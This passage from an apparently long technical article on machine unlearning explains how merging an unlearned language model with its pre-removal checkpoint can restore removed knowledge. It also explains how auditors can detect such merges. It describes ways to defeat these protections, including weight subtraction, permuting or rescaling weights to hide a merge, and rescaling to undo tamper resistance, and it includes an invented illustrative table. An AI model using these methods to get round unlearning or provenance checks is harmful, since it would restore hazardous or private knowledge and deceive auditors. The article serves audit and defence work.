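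Withholding θ₀ doesn't stop the developer's own staff from merging with it, and it doesn't remove traces of the knowledge in θᵤ that relearning could revive. Deleting θ₀ would prevent internal merges, but the developer could no longer run control merges or return to the old version if the removal went wrong.

Withdrawing θ₀ after its public release doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. It might still prevent some accidental merges, because a script that fetches the old model by name would fail until someone supplied another copy.

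A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the material out of the data before training. None of the model's checkpoints will then have learned from it, so merging them with one another can't bring that knowledge back.

The retain-only models in these experiments are the closest test. In the TOFU results above, the retain-only model's extraction strength barely rose after training on forget and retain data together, while RMU's rose about sevenfold. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar but smaller contrast on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. After fine-tuning on retained pictures, the model retrained from scratch recognized 63.5% of the removed ones, compared with 93.4% for SCRUB, 78.9% for added noise and 73.9% for the distance reward.

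Filtering happens before training, so using it to meet a later deletion request requires retraining. A filter can miss relevant documents or discard harmless ones, and a language model may infer some facts from what remains. Filtered material could also return through a merge with another company's model. If both companies fine-tune the same public base and only one filters its data, the two models share most of their training and may merge well.

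It therefore matters when a developer filters the data. A model trained from scratch on filtered data doesn't share a pretrained ancestor with θ₀, so the loss barrier that protects retrained classifiers should also make the two models hard to merge. For a developer who has already published θ₀, full retraining is the most expensive option, but the new model would also contain no trace of the filtered material.

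## How can an auditor test for, or detect, a merge with pre-removal weights?

Before a release, an auditor can merge the unlearned model with its old checkpoint at many merge weights and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns. After a release, an auditor who has both checkpoints can use a short formula to estimate how much of the removal the published weights have lost. An auditor who lacks either checkpoint can learn much less, because most provenance tests only establish which family a model belongs to, and merging with the old checkpoint doesn't change the family.

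### A merge test before release

The auditor needs several sets of weights:

- the old checkpoint θ₀ and the unlearned model θᵤ, at the same precision
- the exact file planned for release, if the developer trained the model further or averaged checkpoints after the unlearning
- a retain-only model and a pre-exposure checkpoint, for control merges
- any other model that still has the knowledge and that people might merge in, such as earlier checkpoints and fine-tunes of θ₀

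A developer who won't hand over θ₀ can run the merges in-house, using the auditor's script and questions.

An auditor could reasonably test merge weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, then steps of 0.1 up to 1. The values are closest together near zero because an engineer who wants to keep the new model's improvements will probably mix in only a little of the old one. If the developer trained the model further after the removal, the auditor should also try adding fractions of −u, which restores the knowledge without weakening the later improvements.

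The auditor should test the model due for release, not a smaller one. Cheng and Amiri measured barriers in forget-set scores along paths between pairs of unlearned models. With a forget set of 1% of the data, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 for models with 1 billion weights to 7.5 for models with 8 billion. If paths back to the pre-removal checkpoint follow the same trend, testing a small model would overstate how hard the large one is to merge.

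At each merge weight, the auditor should measure word-for-word recall, answers to questions and paraphrases, and the probability of the right answer, which can rise long before the model gives it. The questions should be in more than one language, because an English-only test could miss facts that have come back in French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that removing a component shared across languages made a model forget in all of them, while removing a language-specific component mainly affected that language.

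These invented results are for a model that has unlearned 20 authors, with 20 questions about each:

| Merge weight w | Forget questions correct | Same, control merge | Retain questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 5% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 7% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 55% | 87% |
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 88% |

The recovery threshold is about 0.17, but publishing only that number would leave out the early part of the curve. With 400 questions, the sampling error near the start is one or two percentage points, so the rise to 5% could be chance, but the rise to 12% almost certainly isn't. The retain score improves throughout, so it wouldn't alert an engineer to the problem. The control merge recovers less, which is a reason to look for traces of the knowledge in θᵤ. The auditor should also list the authors whose details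 return first.

### Do existing tampering tests include merging?

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review how developers guard models that anyone can download. They list merging among the changes known to weaken a model's safety, and note that researchers had not yet studied merging as an attack on tamper-resistant training.

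They also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, one per organization. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss described a tampering test, which used fine-tuning. None of the documentation mentioned methods for tracing a model's provenance. A developer may have done such work without reporting it, but an outside auditor can't rely on that.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a public toolkit with nine tampering attacks, none of which is a merge. Eight fine-tune the model on harmless or harmful data, and the other perturbs its internal representations while it runs. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models tested. The experiments measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, not whether it lacks knowledge, so they provide little evidence about unlearning. The attacks also start from the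 released model alone, whereas a merge needs a second set of weights.

Their limit on capability loss would be useful in a merge test. For each attack, they try 40 settings and report the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, an attack can score well by wrecking the model. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

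A merge test needs another condition, because the old checkpoint itself (w = 1) would satisfy this one. The auditor could report the largest recovery among merges that also keep most of θᵤ's advantages over θ₀.

### Estimating how much of the removal is missing

The quickest way to check a released model is to compare its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with the hash of the file the auditor tested. The hash changes if even one weight does. Matching hashes therefore rule out a merge after the test, while different hashes show only that something changed.

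Let θᵣ be the released weights (r stands for "released" here, not for the retain-only model). The change since unlearning is d = θᵣ − θᵤ, and the full step back to the old checkpoint is v = θ₀ − θᵤ. A plain merge at merge weight w gives d = wv. Real weights rarely fit exactly, so the auditor looks for the w that leaves the smallest squared error,

‖d − wv‖² = ‖d‖² − 2w⟨d, v⟩ + w²‖v‖²,

where ⟨d, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The derivative with respect to w is zero at

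ŵ = ⟨θᵣ − θᵤ, θ₀ − θᵤ⟩ / ‖θ₀ − θᵤ‖².

The remainder, e = d − ŵv, is at right angles to v. The unexplained share of the squared change is therefore

‖e‖² / ‖d‖² = 1 − cos²(d, v).

In the toy model, θ₀ = (2, 1) and θᵤ = (1.4, 1.2). Suppose the released weights are (1.58, 1.13). Then d = (0.18, −0.07) and v = (0.6, −0.2), so

ŵ = (0.108 + 0.014) / 0.40 = 0.305.

The remainder is (−0.003, −0.009), with a length of about 0.0095. It accounts for 0.24% of the squared change, so a merge fits the released weights very well. An exact merge at w = 0.3 would give (1.58, 1.14), so the released weights could be that merge with one weight later changed by 0.01.

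### Why the estimate should agree across layers

A uniform merge moves every weight the same fraction of the way back, so d = wv holds within each layer, and computing ŵ separately should give the same number for every layer. If each weight in the toy model were its own layer, the two estimates would be 0.18/0.6 = 0.30 and 0.07/0.2 = 0.35. They differ because of the later change of 0.01.

The overall ŵ is an average of the layer estimates, weighted by how far unlearning moved each layer. Layers that unlearning didn't change give no estimate, because the formula becomes 0/0. For RMU, only three layers give an estimate.

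Estimates that differ between layers don't rule out a merge, since merging software can mix the models in a different proportion in each layer. Estimates that change smoothly across layers, or that are 1 in one set of layers and 0 in the rest, would suggest this kind of merge.

### What else can produce a positive estimate?

Further training can also move the weights towards θ₀. If later training adds a change h, the estimate becomes

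ŵ = w + cos(h, v) × ‖h‖ / ‖v‖.

Suppose nobody merged anything, but h is three times as long as v and has a cosine of 0.1 with it. The estimate is 0.3, the same as for a real merge at w = 0.3. But the remainder accounts for 99% of the squared change here, compared with 0% for an exact merge.

Training that moved the weights in a random direction would barely change ŵ. In a model with a billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and v is typically about 0.00003, so even a change 50 times as long as v would shift ŵ by only about 0.002. A clearly positive ŵ without a merge therefore suggests that training has reversed part of the removal, perhaps while repairing skills that unlearning damaged.

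A small remainder doesn't prove a merge either. In the small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, unrelated training moved the weights back almost exactly along the removal vector. An auditor would need training records to distinguish this from a merge, but both are good reasons to test the forget set again.

The estimate can also be positive even if the old checkpoint wasn't one of the merged files. The earlier equal merge of θᵤ with a coding model gave (1.75, 1.3), which has half the removal vector. For that merge, the formula gives 0.475 with 32% unexplained. Averaging checkpoints from before and after unlearning would also produce a positive estimate. It is therefore better to read ŵ as the missing share of the removal than as evidence about which file someone used.

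Low numerical precision makes small changes harder to measure. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, weights near 0.02 are rounded to values about 0.00012 apart, while the typical unlearning change in Chen and colleagues' Llama model was about 0.00002. Rounding errors may largely cancel across many weights, but heavier compression adds more noise. To check a compressed release, the auditor can make test merges, compress them in the same way and compare the results with the release.

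Someone who wants to hide a merge can also reorder the network's units or rescale matching weights without changing its outputs. The auditor would have to undo these changes for ŵ to be meaningful.

### Merges of several models

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, estimate the recipe of a merge with any number of parents. They require the parents' shares to add up to one, choose one parent x₀ as the reference, and fit

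y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀),

where y is the merged model and βᵢ is the share of parent xᵢ. With θᵤ as the reference and θ₀ as the only other parent, β is exactly ŵ. Fitting the raw weights without this constraint fails because related models are almost identical, with cosines of 0.99 or more. The differences between separate fine-tunes are usually close to right angles, which makes their shares much easier to separate.

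The program doesn't need the whole model. It reads about 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of 15 gigabytes, and compares about half a million weights from the same positions in each model. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose makers had published their recipes or ancestry:

| Model | Known origin | Estimate | Program's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two parents, with shares that vary by layer | Attention shares within 0.048 of the recipe | Merge |
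| Monarch-7B | Three parents, at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 from Monarch-7B | Single parent |

The program labels Monarch-7B ambiguous even though the shares are nearly right. It labels a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. An exact merge removes nearly all of that error, and a merge followed by fine-tuning removes about 40%. But a fine-tune with no merge can reach about 25%, because adding a parent always improves the fit a little. Monarch-7B reached only 22%, partly because of random error from the DARE step in its recipe.

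If someone partly merged away a removal and then trained the model for a long time, the removal would probably also fall below 30%, even if the estimated share were accurate. Using only a sample of the weights would make that estimate less reliable. A random later change 50 times as long as v typically shifts ŵ by about 0.07 with half a million weights and 0.002 with a billion, so the auditor should use the full weights in such cases. Bin Adil and Aamir did not test unlearned models.

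The result also depends on the list of possible parents. When AlphaMonarch-7B's true parent was left off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. An auditor who overlooks a fine-tune of θ₀ could similarly attribute the fine-tune's contribution to θ₀.

### When one of the checkpoints is missing

An auditor who has θᵤ but not θ₀ can see that the toy weights changed by (0.18, −0.07), but can't tell whether the change moved them towards the old checkpoint. An auditor who has θ₀ but not θᵤ can see that the released model differs from the old one by (−0.42, 0.13). That difference could be the full removal update, or what remains of a larger one after a merge. Either auditor can still test the released model on the forget set, which shows whether the knowledge is available but not why.

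At the time of the removal, a developer could deposit modelDNA fingerprints of θ₀ and θᵤ with an auditor, who could later estimate ŵ without having either full model. Each fingerprint contains the sampled weights and some summary statistics, and takes up about 1.5 megabytes.

### What do provenance tests achieve on merged models?

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two sets of weights and calculates an exact p-value for the hypothesis that they were trained independently. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of published models. But θ₀, θᵤ and all their merges are related, so the tests would give the same result for a merged model as for an unmerged one.

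Similarity scores have the same limitation, because they can identify a merge's parents but don't give each parent's share. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a published merge with its three parents and found that the cosine similarity of the weights was about 0.999 for each. Its own method, which measures how a model's attention shifts when one word in a prompt changes, scored the parents 0.97, 0.96 and 1.00. *FNF* (2026) traced a merge of the same three models from patterns in its internal activity.

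Other methods work without access to the weights:

- *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated control models.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they are fairly costly and require part of the record of what the original model trained on and in what order.
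- *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers family trees from the probabilities that models give to chosen texts. A tree allows each model only one parent, so it can't represent a merge.

A developer can also implant a fingerprint, a hidden behaviour that identifies its model. Many fingerprints fade when someone merges the model. *CTCC* (2025) reports tests in which the HashChain method failed even when the fingerprinted model made up 80% of the merge. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) made a model memorize ordinary news articles and looked for traces of that memorization. They could still detect this fingerprint when the model made up 10% of the merge. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports a fingerprint that survived four merging methods at a 40% share.

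A fingerprint can reveal a merge with θ₀ only if it is in θ₀ but not in θᵤ. A fingerprint added before the removal would normally be in both. A developer could instead add one to the archived copy of θ₀ after making θᵤ, then look for it in later releases. This would only catch merges that used the marked copy.

### Unlearning as a fingerprint

In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted models by making them unlearn specific answers, so their experiment also tests how well unlearning survives merging. They made Mistral-7B unlearn its answers to 100 questions, then merged it with Mistral's instruction-following version, which had not unlearned them. They counted an answer as forgotten if the model gave it a probability below 0.001 or produced text that barely overlapped with it.

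| Unlearned model's share | Still forgotten, task arithmetic | Still forgotten, TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 30% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 100% |

At a 40% share, the task-arithmetic merge had lost 60% of the removal vector, yet almost every answer still counted as forgotten, probably because the unlearning was very strong. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning cut the average probability of the old answers from 0.66 to about 10⁻¹⁷. If the internal score from the earlier toy model changed linearly, the probability would rise past 0.001 when about 19% of the removal was left, close to where the Mistral results change. TIES can keep a removal's changes at full size, which fits its better results.

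A merged model can therefore still get a good forget-set score, and a poor score can also result from further training. By the probability measure, the proportion of answers that still counted as forgotten fell to 61% after 5,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and 23% after 20,000. An auditor who wants to know the cause needs both the behavioural tests and ŵ.

### What could a certificate promise?

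One type of certificate would describe how the developer made the model. Casper and colleagues discuss proof of training, which uses cryptography to show that a developer followed a stated process, such as excluding certain data. If the proof covered every step from unlearning to the released file, it could rule out an undisclosed merge before release. These proofs currently require too much computation to be practical for large training runs. Unlearning and merging require far less, so a proof of only those steps might be more practical. It could not rule out merges that other people make after release.

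A certificate could instead describe the weights, for example by stating that θᵤ contains no information about the removed material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that even this would not guarantee slow recovery through fine-tuning. Information here means mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent.

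In their simplest example, the input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is also X, and the model outputs aX. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, its output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one training step of size 1 changes a from 0 to 1 and makes every answer correct.

A merge would defeat the same certificate without any training. If the old checkpoint has a = 1, the merged model outputs wX, which has the correct sign whenever w is above zero.

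Recovery speed also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying an attention layer's query weights by 8 and dividing its key weights by 8 leaves the outputs the same but changes the effect of each training step. Rosati and colleagues tried this on two language models with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on data filtered to exclude hazardous material. They then fine-tuned both on WMDP's biosecurity questions for 293 steps.

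| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions and much of it on new ones. The attack was fine-tuning, so the result doesn't weaken the case for filtering as a protection against merging.

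Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee must also limit how an attack can change the model. For merging, this means specifying which other models, merge recipes and range of w it covers. For example, an auditor could certify that plain merges of one specific θᵤ with one specific θ₀, at tested values of w up to 0.2, correctly answered at most 5% of a fixed set of questions. Anyone with both files could check that claim, but it would not cover a fine-tune of θ₀, a subtraction of u, or a copy of θᵤ rescaled before merging.
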